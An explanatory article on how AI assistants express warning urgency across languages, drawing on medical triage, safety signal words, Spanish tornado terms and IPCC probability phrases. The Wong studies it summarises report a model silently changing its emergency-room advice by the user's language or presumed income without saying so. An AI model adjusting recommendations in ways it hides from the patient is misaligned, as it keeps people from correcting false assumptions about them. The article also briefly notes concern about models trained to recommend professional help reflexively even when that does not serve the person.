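# How AI assistants should express the urgency of warnings in different languages and cultures

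## What makes a warning urgent, and what can change when the language changes?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs built on large language models, which learn to write from vast amounts of text. People use them in dozens of languages, and some ask about dangers such as a smell of gas, a double dose of medicine or a river rising behind the house. A useful answer gives the facts of the risk and conveys how much it matters. How serious the risk sounds depends on the words used and on the sort of warnings the person is used to, and both vary between languages and communities. The developers of an assistant have to decide how it will warn people almost everywhere, and whether it should describe the same danger in equally strong words each time.

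A 38-year-old woman might write to an assistant, in English, Japanese, Hindi or Arabic, that she has had a headache for two weeks. Painkillers don't help, her vision blurs when she reads, and she feels sick in the mornings. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave a case much like this to one of Google's models in six languages. Wong chose the symptoms because they fit anything from a tension headache to raised pressure inside the skull. The assistant can send her to an emergency room tonight or to her own doctor this week, and it can word either recommendation gently or bluntly.

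### The components of urgency

Urgency depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it could come, and what the listener can do about it. In the headache case, these factors support rather different levels of urgency.

The harm is unlikely. A headache in a patient with no other symptoms or signs points to a brain tumour only 0.2% of the time, as Skrobot, Chin and colleagues note in *Identification of papilloedema in general practice in England* (2026). This woman's other symptoms raise the figure. *Direct access CT for suspicion of brain tumour*, an analysis of five years of head scans in patients referred from primary care, put the chance of a tumour at about 3% when the symptoms met referral guidelines. Her risk may differ from that figure because it leaves out other causes of raised pressure. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026),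 which uses nearly the same message, Wong lists two: a clot in the veins that drain the brain, and idiopathic intracranial hypertension, in which the pressure rises for no known reason.

Any of these causes can do grave harm. A tumour or a clot can kill, and some patients with idiopathic intracranial hypertension permanently lose their sight, as Mollan, Davies and colleagues report in *Idiopathic intracranial hypertension* (2018), a consensus guideline for doctors.

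How soon she needs care is harder to determine. Having had symptoms for two weeks doesn't show that waiting another week is safe. Mollan and colleagues call for a brain scan within 24 hours once a doctor finds papilloedema, the swelling of the optic nerve that raised pressure causes. They also describe a fulminant form of the disease in which sight declines steeply within four weeks of diagnosis. She can't judge how long she has by her own eyesight, either. The loss begins at the edge of the visual field, where patients seldom notice it early, according to *Bridging the Gap between Ophthalmology and Emergency Medicine in Community-Based Emergency Departments*, a guide for emergency staff.

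She can also do a good deal about the risk. A doctor or an optometrist can check for swelling at the back of her eye, and surgeons can try to preserve her sight if it begins to fail. Without these options, the risk would be just as serious, but she would have much less reason to hurry.

Designers of public warnings have long kept some of these components apart. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, a 2010 technical standard for emergency alerts, has separate codes for severity, certainty and urgency, and the urgency code covers only how soon people should act. Recommended actions go in other fields. The codes are coarse. For example, the certainty value "Possible" covers any chance up to about 50%, so a 3% chance and a 45% chance could carry the same label. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings*, a short guide to disaster messages, lists the source, the hazard and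 its impact, the location, the protective action and the time, but has no separate entry for likelihood.

Listeners do not always combine the components of a warning as its designers intend. Some weather warnings merge likelihood and severity into a single colour, so amber can stand for different mixtures of the two, as Leeds University Business School explains in *Using categories to communicate risk information*. *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023) reports an online experiment on such mixtures with 550 UK residents. Among people who saw both the probability and the impact spelled out, an amber warning of probable, moderate harm drew more concern and more intention to act than one of improbable, severe harm. That may be reasonable, but they also rated the moderate harm as more severe, which contradicted the stated facts. The woman's headache also involves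 an improbable, severe harm. If people treat medical risks as these residents treated bad weather, telling her the odds accurately could leave her less worried than she should be.

### Four steps between the danger and the listener

An AI assistant giving a warning estimates the risk, decides whether it is high enough to call for action, and chooses its words. The reader then judges how urgent the warning is. Changing the language can affect any of these steps without affecting the others.

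The estimate is the assistant's assessment of the four components, as far as the message allows one. It can differ between languages if the model interprets one language less accurately than another, or if a translation omits that the nausea comes in the mornings. Even if two answers are based on the same estimate, they can still differ at every later step.

The action threshold is the level of risk above which a speaker recommends a given action, such as going to an emergency room. A little arithmetic shows why two careful advisers might set it differently. Let p be the probability that the cause is serious. Let B be the benefit of seeing a doctor tonight, compared with later, if it is serious, and C the cost of going tonight if it is not. Going tonight is worth it on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

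p > C / (B + C).

If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If B is 20 times C, it is 1/21, or nearly 5%. If the estimate for the headache is 3%, an adviser with the 2% threshold sends the woman to the emergency room, while an adviser with the 5% threshold tells her to see her own doctor, even though they agree on how ill she is likely to be.

B and C depend heavily on local health care. Skrobot and colleagues gave 45 English general practitioners the case of a patient with a headache, along with a photograph of the back of the eye. Nearly half (49%) recommended a community optometrist rather than the hospital, whether or not they thought the patient had papilloedema. One doctor said that patients on the routine hospital route wait three to six months, which raises B, and so tended to send them all to the emergency department. Another, considering a second patient who felt well,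 did not want him to wait there for eight hours before a junior doctor saw him. Such a long wait in the emergency department raises C. Needless referrals to hospital eye services can also harm other patients by delaying the diagnosis of people who do have brain tumours.

Developers can design a system to keep the threshold separate from the estimate. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates each message into English and another step identifies the symptoms, but fixed rules decide whether those symptoms are an emergency. Under these rules, abdominal pain counts as an emergency when it occurs with vaginal bleeding, but not on its own. The same rules therefore apply to two women in the same condition, whatever language they write in, though an error in translating a message or identifying symptoms could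 still lead the system to classify them differently.

Word choice also affects how urgent a warning sounds. Two answers can both tell the woman to see a doctor today, with one beginning "It might be worth" and the other "You need to". Hedges such as "I think" express less certainty, and strengtheners such as "definitely" express more. Printed warnings often use a signal word, such as DANGER or CAUTION, to show how serious a hazard is. An American standard for safety signs reserves DANGER for hazards that will kill or seriously injure people who do not avoid them, and uses WARNING for hazards that could. Researchers call this practice "hazard matching", and *A Multi Dimensional Analysis of Warning Signal Words* (Hellier, Aldrich and colleagues, 2007) reports results that support it.

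Perceived urgency is how strongly a person feels, after reading or hearing a warning, that she must act now. It depends on more than the words. In *Perceived Urgency in Speech Warnings*, Weedon, Hellier and colleagues had people rate signal words spoken in an urgent, a non-urgent and a monotone style, and the ratings differed with the style. Written text has no tone of voice, but readers still bring expectations to it. Some of these come from their community's alarm norm, which is the strength, frequency and directness it treats as ordinary in warnings. A reader whose doctors have always spoken mildly may find "You should see a doctor today" grave. If she grew up with warnings in red banners and capital letters, she may read a faithful translation of that sentence as routine politeness and not go that day.

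### Adapting the words and adapting the advice

Under a fixed-wording policy, an AI assistant uses the literal equivalent of the same warning in every language. Developers might choose "You should see a doctor today, because this could threaten your sight" and have it translated closely everywhere. Under a fixed-meaning policy, developers choose the level of risk to convey, and the wording varies so that people understand the same level of risk in each language. The Japanese sentence could then be milder or stronger than the English one, depending on how Japanese readers take it. Fixed wording is easier to check, while fixed meaning allows for differences between readers.

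Fixed wording and fixed meaning should both be judged by whether they produce calibrated urgency, which means that the urgency each group of listeners perceives matches the best estimate of the risk. Fixed wording would achieve this if the translated words were equally strong and alarm norms were the same everywhere. Fixed meaning aims at it more directly but can also fail, because a listener may understand that the chance is 3% and still feel no need to act.

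The alerting standard shows how a warning's meaning could stay the same across languages. One alert can hold several blocks of text, each tagged with its language. The sender can give every block the same codes for severity, certainty and urgency, and write a separate headline for the readers of each language.

Adapting a warning's wording for Japanese readers doesn't change what it recommends. A model might also change the recommendation itself because the message is in Japanese, and at least one model has changed its recommendations with the language. In Wong's six-language test, average severity scores stayed between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10, but the share of answers recommending an emergency room ranged from 0% to 30% depending on the language. The similar scores are good but incomplete evidence that the model's underlying estimates agreed, because a severity score may capture how bad the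 harm would be better than how likely it is. Wong attributes the difference in recommendations to the model inferring a country from the language and applying that country's habits of care. That inference is correct for a woman in Osaka, and the advice may well be sensible for her, but a Hindi speaker in San Francisco gets advice meant for India.

People with the same symptoms should sometimes get different advice, because B and C depend on where the patient is and what care she can reach. Her language is often a poor clue to either. Wong recommends telling the model the patient's location, or having the model ask for it. Language would then determine how the model communicates, but not what it recommends.

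A related experiment found the same problem without changing the language. Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, kept the headache message in English and added a line about the sender's circumstances. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended the emergency room in 23% of answers to someone from one of the "nicer postcodes" and 73% of answers to someone in public housing, though its severity scores were again nearly constant. Wong acknowledges that a poorer patient may have no other way to see a doctor soon, and does not call the referrals wrong. Wong's objection is that the model makes the adjustment without telling the patient, whereas a clinician who allows for access to care can say so, and the patient can correct a false assumption.

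Wong also argues that these symptoms need urgent evaluation in every patient. If so, the low rate for wealthier patients is the more worrying result. This argument is slightly at odds with the language paper, where Wong calls nearly the same symptoms clinically ambiguous, though urgent evaluation need not mean an emergency room. The English doctors' disagreement suggests that the right threshold is far from obvious even within one country.

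### How a language model comes by its warning habits

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, and the model learns from it how people in each language talk about danger. Japanese writing about headaches comes largely from people who live in Japan, use Japanese clinics and share Japanese expectations about warnings. Much of the English writing comes from Americans, who have their own expectations. This stage of training doesn't separate the content of a warning from the local custom of giving it. A typical collection also contains far more English than Hindi, so a model's habits in Hindi may be based on relatively little Hindi text or carried over from English.

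Next, human raters compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like those. Raters who find blunt warnings rude make the model's warnings softer, while those who worry about missed diagnoses make it more likely to send people to the emergency room. If most raters share a norm about how alarming a warning should sound, the model can apply that norm in languages whose speakers do not share it. Raters also judge how an answer reads, usually without learning whether the patient had a tumour.

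In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic's model should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) direct the model to refer users by default to emergency services, or give basic safety information, when human life is at risk. They also object to unnecessary warnings and list "creating false urgency" as a form of manipulation. They worry that training a model on a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help on emotional topics even when this does not serve the person, might teach it to put protecting itself above meeting the person's needs. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude itself generates training material from the document, including conversations to which it is relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses.

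OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, which it revised in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The company trains its models to follow the document and evaluates them against it. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. It adds that different aspects of behaviour, including expressing calibrated uncertainty, often require different techniques.

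Written rules leave much about a warning unspecified. For example, a rule may tell a model to refer people to emergency services when life is at risk, without specifying whether a 3% chance of a brain tumour qualifies or how firm the sentence should be in Hindi. How the model handles such cases will depend largely on the text it learned from and the preferences of the people who rated its responses.

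## Do warning words have the same strength in every language?

AI companies' rules for their models rarely specify how strong the wording of a warning should be. Manufacturers of machines and chemicals must follow much stricter rules, which tie each signal word to a level of hazard, and researchers have tested for decades whether readers understand the words that way. The results matter for fixed wording, which works only if a translated word is as strong as the original. Translated signal words seem to keep their order of strength fairly well, but how strong each one sounds is less predictable, and even official translators disagree about which words are equivalent.

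### The ranking in the safety standards

The American standard for safety signs, ANSI Z535, has two more signal words below DANGER and WARNING. According to Kollmorgen's *Safety Words*, a reference page from a manufacturer of electric motors, CAUTION means that minor or moderate injury could happen, and NOTICE means that property could be damaged. The international standard, ISO 3864, puts DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION in the same order, for high, medium and low risk, and gives them red, orange and yellow panels.

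The American definitions mix two of the components of urgency, likelihood and severity. WARNING lowers the likelihood of death or serious injury from the "will" of DANGER to "could", while CAUTION lowers the severity of the harm. Readers can't tell this from the words alone unless they know the standard, and most presumably don't.

Readers distinguish the standards' three levels only roughly. In a 1994 experiment, people judged the words DANGER, WARNING and CAUTION on white, yellow, orange and red backgrounds. They generally ranked DANGER highest, WARNING second and CAUTION lowest. They agreed most about DANGER, especially on red, but some put CAUTION above WARNING, and they agreed little about which colours suited those two words. When they rated how serious and how probable an injury would be, they scored CAUTION and WARNING much closer to each other than to DANGER. Even a perfect translation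 of WARNING and CAUTION would carry over this confusion.

Signal words differ in more than strength. Hellier and colleagues asked people how similar 17 signal words were to one another, then looked for the smallest set of dimensions that would account for the ratings, much as one could reconstruct a map from the distances between towns. The three dimensions they found were the level of hazard, how explicitly the word implied a risk, and how explicitly it gave an instruction. A follow-up study supported their interpretation of the first two.

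A translated warning word can match the original in strength but differ from it in other ways. The Spanish *amenaza* ("threat") refers to a danger but isn't an instruction, while *alerta* ("alert") sounds more like an instruction to pay attention. A translator could find the two about equally strong and still have good reason to prefer one.

### Same order, different strength

People of different ages and levels of English rank English signal words in much the same order. Researchers asked 298 American schoolchildren in the fourth to eighth grades and 70 undergraduates how careful they would be after seeing each of 43 words, then gave the same words to 98 older people and 135 people whose first language was not English. The order was consistent across the groups. Grant, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Multilingual Audiences*, a review of research on product warnings, cite this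 work as evidence that non-native speakers can tell WARNING from CAUTION. They add that people who know little or nothing of a language may not fully understand a warning written in it, or may disregard it.

The groups agreed less on how strong each word was than on the order of the words. The younger students generally gave higher ratings than the undergraduates, meaning they said the same word would make them more careful. This matters for calibrating urgency because two groups can agree that DANGER is worse than CAUTION while one reacts much more strongly to CAUTION. The same label will then be too strong for one group or too weak for the other. The children and the non-native speakers also often left certain words blank because they didn't know them, and the researchers drew up a short list of terms that at least 95% of the youngest children and 80% of the non-native speakers understood.

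Yu, Chan and Salvendy (2004) tested Chinese signal words rather than English ones in *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words and surround shapes*. They had 120 people in mainland China rate 16 words and compared the results with American ones. Both populations perceived similar levels of hazard in a given word. In a further experiment, they combined six words with five surrounding shapes for another 120 people, who ranked the shapes almost exactly as Americans did. Yu and colleagues concluded that the differences between the two countries were minor, but still advised care in designing signs for different populations.

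This is the best evidence here for fixed wording, because Chinese and English are unrelated languages. But people in different countries may use rating scales differently, so similar scores don't guarantee that the words feel equally strong. Yu and colleagues also found strong effects of gender, age and career, which suggests that a single average for Chinese readers hides large differences among them. The finding also covers only one pair of languages and tests words alone on a sign, whereas an AI assistant would use them in sentences.

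People in different countries can agree about warning words but still respond differently to a label's pictures and colors. Grant and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Lesch and colleagues in which American and Chinese participants both understood warning pictures such as a skull and crossbones, but the Americans generally perceived more hazard in them. The Americans also perceived more hazard in red and yellow warnings, while the Chinese participants perceived more in green ones.

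Pictures therefore can't easily replace translation, and some people don't understand them. In another experiment, only 58% of Ghanaian workers correctly identified the "prohibition" symbol. In Singapore, 27% of older people who did not speak English understood any of an English-only prescription label. Adding pictures raised this to 46%. With text in a second language it was 66%, and adding pictures then made no further difference. Text that people could read helped more than pictures, so the words are worth choosing carefully.

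### Translations on machines and chemicals

People have already chosen equivalents for these signal words in most major languages. Kollmorgen, for example, gives German, French, Italian and Spanish words for use on machinery. Chemical labels follow a separate system, the United Nations' Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which has only two signal words: "Danger" for more severe hazards and "Warning" for less severe ones. The European Union applies the GHS through its CLP regulation, which has official versions in all the EU's languages.

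| Language | Machinery: DANGER | Machinery: WARNING | Machinery: CAUTION | Machinery: NOTICE | Chemicals: "Danger" | Chemicals: "Warning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Gefahr | Warnung | Vorsicht | Hinweis | Gefahr | Achtung |
| French | Danger | Avertissement | Attention | Avis | Danger | Attention |
| Italian | Pericolo | Avvertenza | Attenzione | Avviso | Pericolo | Attenzione |
| Spanish | Peligro | Advertencia | Atención | Aviso | Peligro | Atención |

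French, German, Italian and Spanish each use the same word for DANGER on machines and chemicals. This fits the rating studies, in which people also agreed most about DANGER. All four languages use one word for WARNING on machines and another on chemicals. In French, Italian and Spanish, the chemical word for "Warning" is the machinery word for CAUTION. German chemical labels use *Achtung*, which isn't on the machinery list.

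A French worker may therefore see *Attention* both on a machine that could bruise a hand and on a bottle of a suspected carcinogen, since the chemical rules give such substances the weaker of their two words. An English-speaking worker would see "CAUTION" on the machine and "Warning" on the bottle. There is some logic to the French version, which matches the word's rank rather than translating it literally. "Warning" is the lowest level on a chemical label, and *Attention* is the lowest level for injuries on a machine.

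For an AI assistant, fixed wording is therefore less well defined than it sounds. A developer who wants the literal Spanish equivalent of "warning" could justify either *advertencia* or *atención*, since each appears in a respectable rulebook. A language model's training text probably contains both, at different levels of hazard. American weather forecasters have chosen a third word, *aviso*, which on Kollmorgen's list means NOTICE and concerns damage to property.

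### The Saragosa tornado

On the evening of May 22, 1987, a tornado destroyed half of Saragosa, a small farming town in Texas. It killed 29 people and injured 121, according to *The Lack of Warnings Before the Saragosa Tornado* (Aguirre, 1988). *Saragosa, Texas, Tornado May 22, 1987* (National Academies, 1991) reports that nearly everyone in the town was of Mexican descent and that 50% to 80% spoke only Spanish. It estimates the population at close to 400, though later accounts give 183.

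The tornado warning failed to protect many of the people who needed it, even though forecasters issued it more than 20 minutes ahead, much earlier than the technology of the time usually allowed. A radio station in the nearby town of Pecos also broadcast the warning in English and Spanish, with safety rules.

Aguirre thought the Spanish wording was part of the reason. According to *¿Aviso o Alerta?* (Trujillo-Falcón, Gaviria Pabón and colleagues, 2022), Aguirre argued that the radio announcers translated "warning" literally as *aviso*, which doesn't convey an imminent threat to life. More broadly, Aguirre concluded that warnings work only if everyone shares a culture or officials adapt the system to several cultures, neither of which was true in Saragosa.

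It is hard to know how much the word mattered. The National Academies report, of which Aguirre was the senior author, describes a county with no recorded tornado deaths between 1916 and 1986, so people had little reason to expect a deadly tornado. The town had no siren or other public warning system. Most of its 40 to 45 cable subscribers were probably watching Univision, a Spanish-language entertainment channel, and no warning appeared on cable. The report also lists as failures the absence of bad weather beforehand, unclear geographical references, and the lack of warnings translated in advance. A stronger word would not have helped the people who never received the warning, and even those who took it seriously had few safe places to go.

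The lack of a prepared translation may matter more than the choice of *aviso*. An announcer had to produce one live, within minutes, while the storm approached. Decades later, a Univision broadcaster described the same difficulty in *Translating Watches and Warnings*, a conference presentation. The broadcaster had to translate each warning mentally while tracking the tornado on air, and found *aviso* "very passive" for a threat to life. Stations chose whatever word they were comfortable with.

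### The survey of Spanish warning words

The Saragosa case suggested that *aviso* was too weak but could not prove it. In 2021, Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues examined the question by surveying 1,550 English speakers and 1,050 Spanish speakers in the United States online, each group in its own language.

American forecasters issue a tornado "watch" when tornadoes are possible and people should be ready, and a "warning" when one is imminent or already happening and people should take shelter at once. The survey's respondents had to tell from a description whether each message was a watch or a warning.

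| Description | Answer | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Correct | 66% | 38% |
| Watch | Chose the word for "warning" | 28% | 49% |
| Watch | Did not know | 6% | 13% |
| Warning | Correct | 79% | 60% |
| Warning | Chose the word for "watch" | 16% | 29% |
| Warning | Did not know | 5% | 11% |

These gaps are large. The 29% in the second half of the table is especially worrying because those people read a description of an imminent tornado, with an instruction to take shelter immediately, and picked the word for the milder message.

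The test was harder in Spanish. American agencies and broadcasters use several Spanish terms for "watch" and "warning", and the researchers reproduced that inconsistency by randomly showing each person either *vigilancia* or *amenaza* for "watch" and either *aviso* or *alerta* for "warning". Some people therefore had to choose between *amenaza* ("threat") and *aviso* ("notice"). Anyone going by the ordinary meanings would have matched the threat to the imminent tornado and the notice to the possible one, and would have got both wrong.

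The wording of the Spanish questions may have added to the problem by drawing Spanish speakers towards *alerta*, which was the correct answer for the warning but not for the watch. The questions called each message *esta alerta* ("this alert"), and *alerta* was also one of the possible answers. The English questions also said "this alert", but "alert" was not a possible answer.

The watch result seems to fit both explanations. Excluding people who said they didn't know, about 44% of Spanish speakers chose correctly, less than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Something seems to have pushed people towards the wrong word, but the published shares combine all four pairings, so we can't tell from them how people understood the official pair, *vigilancia* and *aviso*.

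The survey's other task gives clearer evidence about the words themselves because it measures perceived urgency almost directly. The Spanish speakers rated how urgently each of six words called for protective action, from 1 (not at all urgent) to 5 (extremely urgent).

| Spanish word | Closest English word | Average urgency | Use for tornado messages at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| emergencia | emergency | 4.11 | Weather service, for the rare "tornado emergency" |
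| amenaza | threat | 3.75 | FEMA, for a watch, on social media |
| alerta | alert | 3.63 | Some broadcasters, for a warning |
| advertencia | warning | 3.51 | FEMA, for both watches and warnings |
| aviso | notice | 3.33 | Weather service and FEMA, for a warning |
| vigilancia | watch | 3.27 | Weather service and FEMA, for a watch |

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was using one word for both watches and warnings, and also had a stronger word for watches than for warnings. Even NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, mixed up FEMA's social media terms when it announced the study.

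Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues recommended *alerta* for a warning and *vigilancia* for a watch. They took this as support for the fixed-meaning policy, which translates a warning's meaning rather than its words. They passed over *emergencia* because forecasters need it for confirmed, catastrophic tornadoes. *Amenaza* scored higher than *alerta* overall, but they chose *alerta* because FEMA was already using *amenaza* for watches and people who spoke no English rated *alerta* higher. The last reason is rather weak. People who speak no English depend most on the Spanish word, but they made up only 3% of the sample, or about 30 people, compared with 8% of Spanish speakers in the census.

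*Alerta* scored only 0.30 points higher than *aviso* on a scale that spans four points. About a thousand people rated the words, so the difference is probably real, but it's a modest improvement for changing the word in every forecast. The stronger argument for the change is that the official terms for a watch ("be ready") and a warning ("take shelter now") were only 0.06 points apart, so Spanish speakers heard almost no difference between them. Replacing *aviso* with *alerta* would widen the gap to 0.36 points.

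The survey supports the claim that *aviso* is weaker than several other Spanish words, but not that the Spanish words are weaker than the English ones, because nobody rated the English words on the same scale. NOAA nevertheless announced that the Spanish words did not carry the same urgency as the English ones. That may well be true, and Trujillo-Falcón told the agency that *aviso* sounds more like advice from a parent.

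The survey also didn't measure what people do when a warning arrives. *Linguistic Challenges in Severe Weather Communication* (Pabón, Krocak and colleagues, 2025) later compared 14,341 people using several years of the same surveys, and found that Spanish speakers were less likely than English speakers to receive tornado warnings, understand them and respond to them. The strength of a signal word can't explain the difference in reception, because people have to receive a warning before its wording can affect them. Some of the difference in understanding may also come from experience. Many immigrants come from places where tornadoes are rare, and an unfamiliar warning system would be confusing however well the warnings were worded.

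People of Mexican, Puerto Rican, Cuban and other origins all ranked *vigilancia* and *aviso* lowest, so one choice of words could probably serve them all. But *Hazardous Weather Communication En Español* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bermúdez and colleagues, 2021) reports that specialists in Spanish dialects objected to *leve*, the official word for a "slight" risk of severe storms. They said that it was mainly used in Spain and that most Latin Americans would not understand it as a level of risk. This was their expert judgement, not the result of a survey of listeners.

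The same article compared how Spanish-language television stations translated the five official levels of storm risk. An Oklahoma station used *elevado* for the highest level, while a Texas station and the official graphic used it for the middle one. Another Texas station used one name for the lowest level in the morning and a different one in the evening. A viewer who learned the scale from one broadcast could badly misjudge the risk reported in another.

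### The words in use now

The National Weather Service has not adopted *alerta*. In 2022 it promised to consider the findings before deciding on its Spanish terms, and Trujillo-Falcón expected any change to follow more research. In August 2026, its Spanish page about tornado safety still used *vigilancia* and *aviso*. The page explains that a *vigilancia* means "be prepared" and an *aviso* means "take action". Explaining the terms may help more than changing the word would, at least for people who read the page before a storm.

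A list of translated terms from April 2026 shows that the National Weather Service isn't consistent either. English uses "warning" for tornadoes, flash floods and floods, but the service calls the first two an *aviso* and the third an *advertencia*. Flash floods usually leave people less time than ordinary floods, yet their warnings use *aviso*, the word that Spanish speakers rated as less urgent. The service has AI translate some hurricane bulletins and does not review all of them before issue (*Soliciting Comments on Experimental Spanish-Translated Tropical Cyclone Products*, 2026), so such choices can now spread without a person checking each message.

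Phone alerts will add another set of warning words. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, published ready-made translations for eighteen kinds of alert in *Required Multilingual Wireless Emergency Alert Templates* (2025). The order requiring these templates appeared in the Federal Register (2025) that December. Phone companies must support them from June 12, 2028, according to APCO International's *FCC Advances New Enhancements for Wireless Emergency Alerts*.

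In the January 2025 templates, the Spanish tornado warning is too strong, the opposite of the fault Aguirre complained of. Its headline announces an *emergencia por tornado*, exactly as the headline for a tornado emergency does. Its text also includes statements that a tornado has been detected in the area and that the situation is life-threatening, which the English template includes only in a tornado emergency. The Spanish and English warnings therefore differ in the facts they report as well as in strength. An English speaker and a Spanish speaker in the same house could receive the same warning, and only the Spanish speaker would read that a tornado had been detected.

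Smaller differences disappear in other languages too. In English, a flash flood warning describes a "dangerous" situation and a flash flood emergency an "extremely dangerous" one. The Spanish, French and German templates say "extremely dangerous" for both, while the Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese ones keep the distinction. In French, a tornado warning is an *avis*, the word used for NOTICE on machinery, and a tornado emergency is a *risque* ("risk"), which hardly sounds more urgent. In Chinese, a tornado warning is a *jingbao* ("alarm") in the simplified version but a *yujing* ("advance warning") in the traditional one.

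An AI assistant asked to explain an American tornado warning in Spanish can find official support for *aviso*, rated 3.33 on the urgency scale, or *emergencia*, rated 4.11. The difference between them is more than twice the gap between *aviso* and the word that researchers want to replace it with. Grant and colleagues found no research on how well AI translates warnings, so there is little to guide the choice. But the assistant has more room to explain than a sign or a headline does. The English and Spanish templates include the same instruction to take shelter immediately in a basement or an interior room, and a reader who gets that instruction depends much less on whether the warning is called an *aviso* or an *alerta*.

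## Do words of probability and certainty mean the same to listeners everywhere?

An AI assistant's warnings rely more on probability phrases, hedges and strengtheners than on signal words. A probability phrase such as "unlikely" describes the danger, while a hedge or strengthener describes how sure the speaker is. Speakers of the same language disagree about what these expressions mean, and the meanings also differ systematically between languages. Putting numbers beside the words reduces the disagreement, but by less than one might hope.

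### The climate panel's phrases in 17 languages

Some of the best evidence comes from research on how people read climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines each of its probability phrases numerically, so that "likely", for example, means a probability above 66%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study published in 2014 that tested whether the public reads four of these phrases as the panel intends. Budescu and colleagues collected 10,792 valid responses in 24 countries and 17 languages, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. Each person read eight sentences from the reports and estimated the probability the writers had in mind, with a lower and an upper bound.

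The researchers randomly assigned people to read the sentences either with the panel's conversion table, as in the reports, or with the range beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

| Phrase | Intended probability | Correct with a separate table | Correct with the range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 37% | 43% |
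| Likely | Above 66% | 37% | 48% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 19% | 38% |

In every sample, people interpreted the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Budescu's university, Fordham. An assistant that used the panel's phrases would therefore make near-certain dangers sound less likely than they are, and remote ones more likely.

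Putting the ranges in the sentences doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme phrases and raised the average from 27% to 40%. It also made people's interpretations more similar across languages, though by different amounts in different samples. But 60% of the estimates still fell outside the range given in the sentence. Budescu suggested to the news site SciDev.Net that some people may have let their own views of the climate influence their answers (Verma, Howgego and Padma). A woman who is convinced that her headaches come from stress might likewise let that belief influence how she interprets "a 3% chance of a tumour".

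One of the panel's authors, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no need for a change and told Verma and colleagues that policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the current descriptions. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that they understood the descriptions, because people who misread a phrase don't usually realize it.

Another remedy is to change the definitions to fit how readers already understand the phrases. Budescu and colleagues based new definitions on their American sample's answers. About 40% of British and Australian interpretations matched these definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's. Including the panel's ranges in the sentences had improved agreement by roughly as much. However, the new definitions were developed and tested only in English-speaking countries, so other languages might need different ones.

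### Chinese and British readers

A smaller comparison better shows how differently readers of two languages can interpret probability phrases when they have no numbers. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) asked people in Britain and China what probability each of the panel's seven phrases implied, without showing them the panel's ranges. They first asked 110 psychology students in London and 84 in Jinan, China, then repeated the study with 80 people in Hyde Park and 105 in a park in Jinan.

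The median Chinese estimate for "likely" was 50% in both studies, the same as for "about as likely as not". For "very likely" it was 70%. For "virtually certain", which the panel reserves for probabilities above 99%, it was 86.5% among the students and 80% in the park. The British students' estimates were on average 32 percentage points from the midpoint, compared with 20 for the Chinese students. The Chinese students also disagreed more with one another. The middle half of their estimates for a phrase spanned about 26 points on average, compared with 13 for the British students, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

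The differences varied in direction. In the parks, British estimates for "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely" were the ones closer to 50%. The researchers overheard one British participant choosing a high number for the second phrase because "exceptionally" sounded so positive.

Some of the gap is due to translation. The panel's Chinese report used *bu keneng* for "unlikely", but the phrase means "impossible", and 51% of the Chinese students put its probability at zero. Harris and colleagues used a better translation, *bu da keneng*, for their main comparison. The panel's word for "likely", *keneng*, is also a poor match. In an earlier study that Harris and colleagues cite, Chinese speakers used it for probabilities from 20% to 95%. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gap comes from Chinese readers thinking differently about probability and how much comes from poor translation.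 Harris and colleagues did not try to separate the two, and the effect on someone reading a warning is much the same either way. They recommended adding numbers to the phrases, since numbers don't need translating.

### Putting numbers beside the words

Probability words are a particular problem in medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average, with wide variation. If an assistant called a 3% chance of a brain tumour "rare", the average reader would think the risk was about three times as high as it is. Harris and colleagues note that people read higher probabilities into a phrase when the outcome is very bad. The same word can therefore suggest a higher risk for a tumour than for a rash, so a developer can't assign each word a single probability.

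Language models can interpret these words differently from the people they talk to. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 English phrases. The models ranked the phrases as people do and gave most of them similar, though generally slightly higher, values. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. If a model writes "it's possible that this is serious" to mean an even chance, many readers will underestimate the danger. That study covered only English, but *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that older models matched people on some English phrases and differed from them in Chinese contexts.

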